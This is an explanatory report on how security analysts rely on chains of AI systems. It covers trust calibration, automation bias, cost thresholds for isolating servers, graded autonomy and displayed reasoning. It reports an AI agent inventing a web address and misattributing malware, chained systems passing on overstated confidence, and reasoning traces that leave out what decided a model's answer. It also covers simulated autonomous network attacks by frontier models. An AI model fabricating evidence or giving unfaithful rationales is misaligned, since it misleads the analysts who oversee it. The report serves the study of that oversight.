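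A SOC could make a similar correction using old cases. If the lookup was right about only 70% of the addresses it identified with 90% confidence, the chain should pass on 70% confidence. But undiscovered false assurances would distort the record.

Even exact probabilities can omit what the next system needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match. Combining these reports doesn't reveal whether they do, but exchanging the connector types does. In a more complicated version, combining probability reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the underlying facts gave it in all 60.

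The program's name in the payroll example is a fact of this kind, and an uncertainty score could not replace it.

Forwarding all the facts doesn't guarantee that the next system will use them correctly. Chu and Shen gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code and asked for one entry. The model was right in 22 of 25 cases. When allowed eight times as much reasoning, it was right in all 25, so the three earlier errors can't have been due to missing information. The tasks were synthetic, though, and three errors is a small number.

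Letting the recipient ask for what it needs can work better than sending everything. Chu and Shen tested two Qwen models using a bulkier format and a tight limit on message length. The models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the table first learned which entry its partner needed, but only 74 when it sent whatever fit. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, often failed at this exchange because it left the request out of its message in 32 of 50 cases.

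In the payroll chain, the recommender could query the log reader for the name of the program that opened the connections, but it would first have to detect that the name is missing from the summary.

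## Trust, reliance and the decision to act

If the recommender does not request the program's name, only the analyst can. The analyst has a paragraph, a proposed action and perhaps a percentage, and must either follow the proposal or investigate further. Their general opinion of the system influences that choice, as do their workload and the consequences of a mistake.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

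Trust is a person's belief about how far they can depend on a system. Reliance is what the person does, which here means accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Trustworthiness is how dependable the system actually is at the task.

The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may leave a trusted tool off because starting it takes more effort than it saves, or follow a distrusted one because forty more alerts are waiting.

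Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short of them. They also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether a person trusts some parts of a system more than others. An analyst may correctly believe that the payroll chain is right nine times out of ten and still trust it too much in this case, because the lookup does badly on rare addresses.

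In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding failures of behaviour: misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without enough thought for how people will perform, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. Clicking "approve" at the end of a chain of AI systems could easily become such a job.

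They attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 events are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of harmless events. It will raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are real. An analyst can reasonably distrust any single alarm from this detector, but ignoring the alarm may still be a mistake.

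### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it, or to miss what it does not report. *Automation*, an older report by Skitka for NASA, calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. Closing the payroll case because the recommender proposed it would be a commission error, even though the analyst takes no action against the server. Overlooking the connections because the detector had not flagged them would be an omission error.

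In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students had to respond to 100 events during a simulated flying task. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68.

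The published averages show how both results can be true. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the 88 events where it was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88. In a SOC, a missed attack might well do more harm than that.

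The students with the aid also underestimated it, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Their trust was too low by Lee and See's definition, but they still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, neither adding a second person nor printing "Verify" beside every instruction reduced either kind of error. The second person also had multiplication problems to work on, which may partly explain why adding them did not help. Training that explained the two errors lowered commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omissions. A SOC that requires two approvals for an action should still test whether the second approver catches errors.

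The participants were students with little at stake, so the error rates don't transfer to professional analysts. The students' task was easier in one respect, because the gauge that contradicted the aid was on the same screen, whereas the payroll analyst would have to open the server's records to find the program's name.

### What acceptance rates leave out

A SOC can easily count how often analysts accept recommendations, and the vendor of a chain may present a rising count as a sign of success. The invented figures below show why a rising count can mislead. In them, an analyst receives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them correct, before and after a change to the interface.

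| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 | 78 |
| Right recommendations rejected (under-reliance) | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (over-reliance) | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 | 4 |
| **All recommendations accepted** | **80** | **94** |
| **Correct decisions** | **84** | **82** |

Acceptance rises by 14 points and correct decisions fall by two. The analyst wrongly rejects six fewer recommendations but wrongly accepts eight more.

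*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several rules of thumb, one of which is that an acceptance rate is excessive when it exceeds the system's accuracy. By that rule, the analyst's 80% was acceptable and the later 94% is too high. But an analyst who accepted 80 of 100 recommendations at random would also satisfy the rule. On average, they would accept 64 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, and correctly reject only 4, so only 68 of their 100 decisions would be correct.

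*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. A person may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them. The participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so there is less evidence about how experts rely on such advice.

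The table also can't separate the effect of the advice from what the analyst already thought. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first judgement already matched the advice. Most of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore asked people to decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

Suppose the analyst had done this before the interface change and been right without the advice in 75 of the 100 cases. The advice corrected 12 of the other 25 judgements and made three of the 75 correct ones wrong, which gives the 84 correct decisions in the table. Of the 80 recommendations the analyst accepted, 65 matched what they had already decided and only 15 changed their mind.

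*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler test, which compares the accuracy of the person and system together with that of the person alone. Here the two figures would be 84 and 75. Either test requires knowing which recommendations were right, and a SOC rarely learns this about the cases it closes. To apply either test, the SOC could mix old cases with known answers into the analysts' work.

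Higher trust or acceptance is therefore not evidence of better or worse decisions. If wrongly rejecting a recommendation did twice as much harm as wrongly accepting one, the interface change would have been an improvement despite the two extra mistakes.

### When acting is right

Costs can be built into the decision directly. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, a the cost of acting when there is no attack, and b the loss that acting prevents when there is one. Acting is better than doing nothing if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

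p · b > (1 − p) · a, and therefore p > a / (a + b)

Isolating an employee's laptop for no reason might cost $500 in lost work, while isolating it during a real attack might prevent a $50,000 loss. Isolation is then worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. If isolating the payroll server for no reason would cost $200,000 and isolating it during a real attack would prevent a $300,000 loss, the threshold is 40%. The detector whose alarms are real 9% of the time would justify isolating the laptop but not the server.

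A 1% threshold can be reasonable even though up to 99 of every 100 isolations could be mistakes. Together, those 99 mistakes would cost $49,500, slightly less than the one real attack among the 100 cases.

The formula includes the cost of disruption only for false alarms, on the assumption that a server under real attack would have to come off the network anyway. If the $200,000 were an additional cost whether or not the attack was real, the analyst should act only when p exceeds a / b, which is 67%.

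Another assumption is that isolation prevents the whole loss, but the attacker may already have copied the payroll data or have access to a second machine. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) warn in *SENTINEL-RL* that isolating a host may merely force the attacker to move elsewhere. The table shows how the threshold shifts when b covers only part of the loss, or when a faster way to restore the machine reduces a.

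| Case | Cost of acting wrongly (a) | Loss prevented (b) | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Laptop, a tenth of the loss prevented | $500 | $5,000 | 9% |
| Payroll server | $200,000 | $300,000 | 40% |
| Payroll server, half of the loss prevented | $200,000 | $150,000 | 57% |
| Payroll server, quick to restore | $20,000 | $300,000 | 6% |

The threshold also determines whether overstated confidence does any harm. In the earlier example, the recommender reported 95% confidence but was right only about 70% of the time. If it proposes closing a case, the chance of an attack is therefore about 30%, not 5%. Both figures are above the laptop's threshold, so the analyst should isolate the laptop either way. Both are below the payroll server's 40% threshold, so the analyst should leave that server connected either way. For the quick-to-restore server, the reported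 5% is just below the 6% threshold, but the true 30% is far above it. The chain's overconfidence would therefore lead the analyst to leave this server connected when it should be isolated.

### Actions that are cheap to undo

Making an action easier to reverse lowers a, which lowers the threshold. In the table, quick restoration cuts the payroll server's threshold from 40% to 6%. A team that rehearses reconnecting its servers can therefore act on much weaker evidence, even if the AI systems don't improve.

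How reversible an action is depends on the action itself and on what it takes to undo it in practice. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates this from who authorises the action. A manager's approval, for example, doesn't make a server easier to restore. Timing also matters. Reconnecting a payroll server takes a few clicks on any day, but if the server was offline on payday, the wages will still be late.

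A milder action may be available as well. Suppose the analyst could block the one suspicious address instead of isolating the server. A mistake would cost $2,000, but the block would prevent only half of the loss, or $150,000, because the attacker might have other addresses. Its threshold is 1.3%. Isolation is now worth choosing over the block only if its extra benefit outweighs its extra cost:

p · 150,000 > (1 − p) · 198,000, and therefore p > 57%

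An analyst who cannot block the address should isolate the server at any probability above 40%. One who can should block the address at probabilities between 1.3% and 57%, and isolate the server only above 57%. If the chain offers a single recommendation to accept or reject, the analyst does not see this choice.

### Graded autonomy

The same reasoning supports graded autonomy, in which AI systems act alone where mistakes are easy to undo and ask for approval elsewhere. With a 1% threshold, almost any serious alert about a laptop justifies isolating it, so a more precise estimate of p from an analyst will seldom change the decision. For the payroll server, the decision depends on whether p is closer to 20% or 60%, and a person may have information that shows which.

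Vallabhaneni and colleagues built a SOC prototype along these lines. It gathers information without needing approval, and carries out reversible measures, such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second AI system has checked the reasoning. It also prepares a script to undo each action. It needs an analyst's approval to disconnect a host. The prototype first tests actions on a simulated copy of the network, partly to avoid quarantining the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find addresses. The paper isn't entirely consistent, because one of its tables lists human sign-off as a requirement for any configuration change.

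Some designs grade a whole agent instead of each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades agents on five levels. At the third level, each action must have human approval, be reversible or come with some way of limiting the harm. A change to stored program code is reversible, but a command to an industrial chemical process is not.

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for SOC work and illustrates them with an AI assistant in a simulated environment. The levels are not an established standard and have not been shown to work in a real SOC.

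| Level | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything | Reading raw logs and blocking addresses by hand |
| 1 | AI advises | A model ranks alerts, and analysts decide what to do |
| 2 | AI prepares actions and waits for approval of critical ones | The system asks before isolating a critical server |
| 3 | AI acts under supervision | The system isolates compromised machines and refers unusual cases |
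| 4 | AI runs the response, and analysts audit it | The system contains ransomware and starts the recovery |

To choose a level, Mohsin and colleagues calculate a degree of autonomy between 0 and 1 from a task's complexity C, its risk R and the analysts' trust T:

autonomy = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R) · (1 − T)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. When both weights are 0.5, autonomy equals trust for the most complex and risky task. When T is 1, the last bracket is zero, so the system receives full autonomy whatever the risk.

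That would be reasonable if T measured trustworthiness and the system never made mistakes. But Mohsin and colleagues describe T as analysts' confidence and calculate it partly from how well the system explains itself. A more persuasive interface could therefore increase a system's autonomy while decisions got worse, as in the reliance table.

Grading autonomy by type of action can also let an upstream error through. The framework assigns high autonomy to blocking a "known malicious" address. In the criminal-group variant, the only basis for calling the address malicious is the mistaken lookup result. The chain would block the new payment service without human approval, which might stop the company's payments.

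Closing a case needs its own grade because, although an analyst can reopen it at any time, the attacker may have finished by then. Closing is right only when p is below the threshold for acting. For a laptop, that threshold is low enough to make automatic isolation easy to justify, but automatic closure is hard to justify because the alert must be about 99% likely to be harmless.

The prototype by Vallabhaneni and colleagues files alerts below a set confidence level in an archive, where human review is optional. It also refers very uncertain cases to a person and runs a second detector alongside, which gives some protection against false assurance. In a test on recorded network data, the prototype missed 13% of the events in staged attacks.

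### Approving every action, or none

The best argument for having a person approve every action is that errors in a chain can repeat. Suppose a false entry in a threat database labels a popular website as criminal, and 400 laptops have visited it. Isolating one laptop costs only $500, but isolating all 400 costs $200,000, as much as wrongly isolating the payroll server. A system that assesses each action separately would approve all of them, but a person would probably become suspicious after the first few. Limiting how many automatic actions can follow from one piece of evidence would provide some of the same protection without a person.

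Approval works only if the approver catches mistakes. In the reliance table after the interface change, the analyst stopped four of 20 wrong recommendations but rejected two right ones, so reviewing 100 recommendations produced a net gain of only two correct decisions. The students in Skitka's study followed most wrong instructions even with accurate gauges in front of them. If each approval takes three minutes, 200 recommendations take ten hours of analysts' time, which leaves less attention for the few that need careful review.

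Those weaknesses are also the best argument for letting software act without human approval. If review adds two correct decisions per hundred and every real attack continues while a recommendation awaits approval, removing the person could reduce total losses. Software can respond in milliseconds. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for their prototype, but this covers only the time until the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, not the time a person takes to approve it.

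This argument is weak in that it counts all decisions equally. Improving two decisions in a hundred may not justify reviewing decisions about laptops, but if one of those two prevents a mistaken isolation of the payroll server, the review has saved $200,000. Without any approvals, the chain may also keep making the same mistake without anyone noticing.

Graded autonomy is therefore the better default, provided that the grades reflect the harm each mistake would cause, including the mistake of doing nothing. Requiring approval for actions on the payroll server helps only if the analyst can learn something the recommender did not know, such as the program's name or a recent change in the payroll department's payment service.

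## Why security teams hesitate, and what waiting costs

An analyst who stops to look for the program's name delays the response, and an attacker may be using that time. Analysts have several reasons to hesitate, though not all of them justify waiting. Most alarms turn out to be harmless, someone has to answer for the decision, a mistaken containment can stop the business, and the tool may have been wrong before.

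### Most alarms are not attacks

Attacks are so rare among the events a SOC monitors that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. When one event in 1,000 is an attack, the earlier detector, which catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless events, is right in only about 9% of its alarms:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.09

Someone who expects 99% of this detector's alarms to be real is ignoring how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9.1%. Reducing the share of harmless events flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 50%.

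In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this reasoning to a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if a detector flagged every intrusion record and only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson expected that if few alarms were real, the person on duty would learn to ignore all of them, but he noted that nobody had tested this in computer security.

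A chain of AI systems can raise the share of correct warnings by investigating each alarm. If it recommends action on 95% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, the analyst receives 9.4 correct recommendations and 10 mistaken ones for every 10,000 events. About 48% are then correct, which is above the 40% threshold for isolating the payroll server. Low base rates are a good reason to expect many mistakes, but they don't show that waiting is better than acting.

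### Correct alarms about harmless activity

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives*. One said that 99% of their alarms were false positives, but that the team still had to look at them. According to the interviews, most false positives were what one participant called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm about a database attack because the same words form a command that deletes data.

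Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, found a similar pattern in 115 million network alerts from one SOC. About 49% were benign triggers, 27% came from attacks that failed, and only 0.01% came from successful attacks. The SOC knew of 11 successful attacks in that period, or roughly a thousand of these alerts per attack, so dismissing one alert may not mean missing the attack.

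A more accurate detector wouldn't remove benign triggers, because the missing information is about the organisation. In the criminal-group variant of the payroll example, hesitating is useful because an analyst can call the payroll department and learn in a few minutes about the new payment service, which was information the chain did not have.

### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the "cry wolf" effect that Axelsson had expected. Volunteers recruited through a university acted as junior analysts and judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. They could escalate an alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it. Nobody told them how reliable the alarms were or whether their decisions were right. The analysis covered 51 people in two groups.

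| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| True alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The mix of alarms can explain the fall from 80% to 33% without any decline in judgement. The published averages imply that the first group escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second group about 23%. If the first group had faced 7 true alarms and 43 false ones, and had escalated each kind at the same rate as before, about 31% of its escalations would have been correct.

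The experiment therefore leaves open whether frequent false alarms made people ignore real ones. The second group's mean detection rate was nine points lower, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.098), and each person in that group saw only seven true alarms. The session also lasted less than an hour, and escalating had no downside for the participants. Years of benign triggers could have a different effect. The clearer result is that the second group took about 40% longer.

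Layman and Roden also cite experiments in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time followed it about that often. This is a poor way to decide, though it may look like well-calibrated trust. If an alarm is right 25% of the time and action is worthwhile when the chance of a real threat is above 1%, the analyst should act on every such alarm. If the threshold is 40%, the analyst should not act on any of them without more evidence.

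### Answering for the decision

Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral candidate, interviewed 32 security professionals about working with AI tools. According to the University at Buffalo's article *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, the professionals asked whether a finding was convincing enough to act on and whether they could later defend the decision to regulators, lawyers or auditors. The article is labeled as written by AI and edited by a staff member, so it is a weaker source than the study.

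An analyst can answer yes to the first question and no to the second. In the payroll case, they might put the probability of an intrusion at 60%, which is enough to justify isolating the server. But if the alarm proved false, they would have only a paragraph of AI-written text to defend their decision, unless an audit log preserved the evidence. Waiting might then protect the analyst but expose the company to a larger expected loss.

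Accountability can also push people towards accepting recommendations. The organisations in Singh's study used second opinions, dual approvals and formal documentation for overriding the AI. If only an override needs a written reason, rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. Requiring a reason for both choices in serious cases would remove that bias.

For some teams, the delay has little to do with trust in AI. An analyst at a company that monitors other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify customers but had no authority to shut anything down. A faster recommendation would not shorten the wait for the customer's decision. Another interviewee said that analysts at such companies tend to raise many alarms to be safe, which passes the uncertainty on to the customer.

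### The fear of disruption

Alahmadi and colleagues also write that most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business. Their example is the American retailer Target, which had installed a $1.6 million malware detector before attackers broke into its network in 2013. The detector raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The attackers stole customers' credit card data. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

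By disabling automatic deletion, Target's staff gave up a response that would probably have been far less disruptive than isolating a server, since it would have removed only one file. However, the Target case is famous because the alarm was real, and people rarely write about the many alarms that teams were right to ignore.

Documented cases of the opposite mistake, isolating a healthy system and stopping legitimate work, are harder to find. OWASP named no real incident for its entry on cascading failures. Companies have little reason to publicise such mistakes, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Fear of this mistake is reasonable for a payroll server, but it doesn't justify the same caution about a laptop or a single file.

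### Bad first experiences

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) studied how people's reliance on a tool changes with experience. Participants triaged a sequence of simulated alerts with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some came to accept its recommendations faster and with less checking. Others encountered misleading recommendations early and kept checking and overriding the system, even after it became more accurate.

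The paper doesn't report the number of participants or the size of these effects, and not all participants were professional analysts. It compares people by whether they were exposed to early errors, yet it also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. The groups may therefore have differed in whether they noticed the errors, and people who notice more errors may be more careful throughout. The study is better evidence that lasting distrust occurs than that early errors cause it.

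Such distrust would be a poor guide to a tool's quality. If a tool is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, 27% of analysts will see at least one mistake in their first three cases. If another tool's errors are also independent but it is right only 60% of the time, 22% of analysts will see none. An analyst who settles on whether to trust a tool after three cases could easily distrust the better one and rely on the worse one.

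### What practitioners report

Surveys show that AI use is widespread, and so are complaints about it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined SOC workflow. Most of the rest used AI individually, without consistent checks. SANS is a training company, so it is more independent than a vendor surveying its own market, although its reports have commercial sponsors.

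A second SANS survey, reported in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), asked 536 practitioners about AI in security more generally. Bromiley works for the security vendor Prophet Security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, 63% reported significant shortcomings in threat detection and response, up from 45% a year earlier. Active use had risen from 50% to 78%, so part of the increase in reported shortcomings may be because more people had a chance to see the tools fail. Trust in AI decisions was the most common barrier to integration, at 40%. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that trust varied by task and that practitioners were comfortable letting AI classify threats.

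FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year. That share is a poor measure of the error rate. If a tool gave bad guidance in one case out of 500, 63% of the people who used it 500 times a year would get bad guidance at least once.

These answers describe what people think and remember about AI tools, so they don't show what an analyst does when a recommendation is on the screen.

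### An AI companion in a working SOC

The most detailed evidence about behaviour comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a 14-month field study at a large university. Two doctoral students joined the university's SOC as analysts, learned its routines and built an AI agent called the Companion. The Companion was a single agent, but each of its lookups depended on the one before, so an early mistake could still affect the final report.

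The Companion followed the same steps as the analysts:

1. It checked an outside internet address against services that record malicious activity.
2. It searched the SOC's logs for the internal machine that had contacted the address.
3. It identified the device and its owner.
4. It wrote a report with a verdict, supporting evidence and a recommended action.

The AI system ran on language models inside the organisation, mostly one with 30 billion parameters. It could read from the SOC's systems but not change them. Analysts could see every step, ask questions and rewrite the standing instructions.

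Managers gave access only to experienced analysts, who chose when to use it. Six of them used it on 108 tickets (case records for alerts) between late April and the end of July 2026, and three handled 100 of those.

Analysts handled only three tickets with the Companion in the first four weeks, even though the text of its lookup results was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, which removed most of the benefit. The researchers then made the Companion attach a screenshot of the relevant page to each lookup. The share of the SOC's tickets handled with it rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. The screenshots may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers also revised the default report layout in July and analysts' shifts varied.

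The screenshots let analysts see at a glance that a lookup result was genuine, because the language model could invent a sentence about a lookup but could not produce an image. Analysts already attached such screenshots to their own reports, and after the change they kept at least some of the Companion's screenshots in 90% of tickets.

However, a screenshot shows only what the outside service returned. In the update-server variant, it would show a real page that wrongly names a software vendor as the owner of the address. The analyst could confirm that the model didn't make up the record, but might then trust the false record even more.

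The analysts kept all or part of the Companion's text in 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. In 34 tickets they removed the recommended action and filed the case as needing no action, though they usually kept the evidence. They never added an action that the Companion had not recommended.

They also caught several errors:

- In one case, an alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background information. The Companion reported the malware as though it were on the computer under investigation, and the analyst closed the case as benign.
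- In another, it invented a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.
- In 12 tickets, its lookups came back empty, and the analyst filled in details such as the device or its user by hand.

Many of the disagreements had no clear right answer. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a service that makes a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at this university often used it, but none of the Companion's tools provided that information.

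The study can't show how many errors the analysts missed, because nobody independently checked the closed tickets. Analysts lowered 8 of the Companion's 30 malicious verdicts but accepted all 38 of its benign ones. All 38 may have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But if any were false assurances, neither the analysts nor the study caught them. Liu and Gao's code-auditing models were also better at resisting false alarms than false assurances.

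Banstola and colleagues consider the results reassuring about excessive trust, but they note that some caution was to be expected because the Companion was not officially approved and analysts used it at their own risk. Official approval might reduce that caution even if the tool stayed the same. By the last two weeks, one analyst was already saying, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

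### Does AI shorten the response?

The same study provides some evidence on speed. The median time from loading a ticket into the Companion to closing it was 11.5 minutes, including interruptions. The table compares the three main users' times with their own earlier estimates for working by hand.

| Analyst | Median with the Companion | Estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
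| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of case |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

From these figures and later interviews, Banstola and colleagues estimate a saving of 30% to 50%. The evidence for A5 is weak because this analyst reported saving ten minutes per ticket, which is more than their estimate for an entire routine ticket. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and nobody timed comparable tickets without it. The study doesn't show that the SOC contained attacks sooner, because closing a ticket is different from stopping an attack.

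Executives tend to be more positive about AI tools than the analysts who use them. In a 2025 survey commissioned by the vendor Exabeam, 71% of executives said AI had improved productivity, compared with 22% of analysts, according to Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*.

### The price of waiting

The best argument against hesitation is that attackers can now automate much of their work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. By May 2026, AISI had found that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos also completed a second simulation, which no model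 had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI points out that the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The results, which measure success rather than speed, therefore show what an attacker might achieve if nobody responded. Bowley (2026) used AISI's April results to calculate, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, that a human expert would still be faster, cheaper and more reliable. This is one blogger's estimate and predates the newer version's results.

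A faster attack makes waiting more expensive because less of the loss is still preventable when the analyst acts. The earlier threshold formula can include this if b stands for the loss that acting immediately would prevent, and d for the share of b that is lost during an investigation. If the investigation always finds the truth and has no other cost, investigating first is better than acting immediately when

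p · b · d < (1 − p) · a

The left side is the expected loss from the delay, and the right side is the expected cost of acting on a false alarm. The table applies this comparison to the payroll server discussed earlier, with a 60% probability of attack, and to the laptop, with a 9% probability. It assumes the preventable loss builds up evenly during the attack.

| | Largest share worth losing to investigate | If the attack takes 20 hours | If it takes one hour |
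|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll server | 44% | 8.9 hours | 27 minutes |
| Laptop | 10% | 2 hours | 6 minutes |

An 11.5-minute investigation, the Companion's median, would be worthwhile for the payroll server even in a one-hour attack. It would take too long for the laptop, which the analyst should isolate first and investigate afterwards. An investigation that sometimes gets the answer wrong would justify less delay in both cases.

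The limits also include the time an alert spends in the queue. If the payroll alert waits half an hour before anyone opens it, the 27 minutes have already passed. A team worried about fast attacks may therefore gain more by sending serious alerts to an analyst sooner than by telling the analyst to trust the recommendation.

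## Displayed reasoning

An analyst who opens the payroll alert may have only a few minutes to judge the recommendation. Many security tools try to help by showing reasons beside it. This displayed reasoning can take at least four forms, which differ in how much they help an analyst find an upstream mistake. The table applies each form to the update-server variant, in which the lookup wrongly reports that an attacker's address belongs to a software vendor.

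| Form | What the analyst might see | Use in finding the lookup's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (which inputs mattered) | The address's owner counted most towards closing the case, followed by the hourly pattern | Marks the owner as important, but not as doubtful |
| Written rationale | The address belongs to a software vendor, and hourly contact fits an update schedule | Repeats the mistake as a fact |
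| Counterfactual (what would have changed the verdict) | If the owner were unknown, the recommendation would be to isolate the server | Reveals that the verdict depends on the owner |
| Checkable evidence | The registry entry for the address, and the log line naming the program that opened the connections | Lets the analyst try a second registry and see that nobody installed the program |

The counterfactual identifies the fact most worth checking, though it doesn't show that the owner is wrong. A language model can make up a counterfactual, so a careful design would change the input, run the system again and display the actual result.

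Feature attribution comes from work on older machine-learning models. A common method, SHAP, measures how a model's score changes when random values replace some of its inputs. Suppose a detector scores the payroll traffic 0.1 with neither a rare address nor an hourly pattern, 0.4 with only the rare address, 0.2 with only the pattern and 0.8 with both. The rare address adds 0.3 without the pattern and 0.6 with it, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.45. The pattern's value is 0.25, and the two values add up to 0.7, the total rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

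Feature scores can be correct and still mean little to an analyst. Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed ten SOC staff an alert about a network scan with its three highest-scoring features. The top one was "No next header for IPv6", a technical detail of the traffic. One participant liked seeing values they would never have thought of checking, but the group didn't think the alert would be faster to analyze than a traditional one. The interviews recorded opinions and didn't test whether the scores improved decisions.

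The argument for displaying reasons depends on three premises: the reasons are faithful, meaning that they report what determined the output; analysts examine them; and examining them reveals errors. A weakness in any one of these limits the benefit. Suppose the display contains a clue to the mistake in 60% of wrong recommendations, analysts read it in 25% of cases, and those who read it notice the clue half the time. Displaying reasons would then expose only 7.5% of wrong recommendations, or 30% if analysts read every display.

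### What a rationale can leave out

Many current language models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can omit the factor that decided the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' displayed reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the displayed reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

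A SOC could run the same test on its own chain by changing one upstream field in an old case, such as the owner of the address, and rerunning the recommender. If the recommendation changed but the rationale didn't mention the owner, the rationale would be unfaithful in that case.

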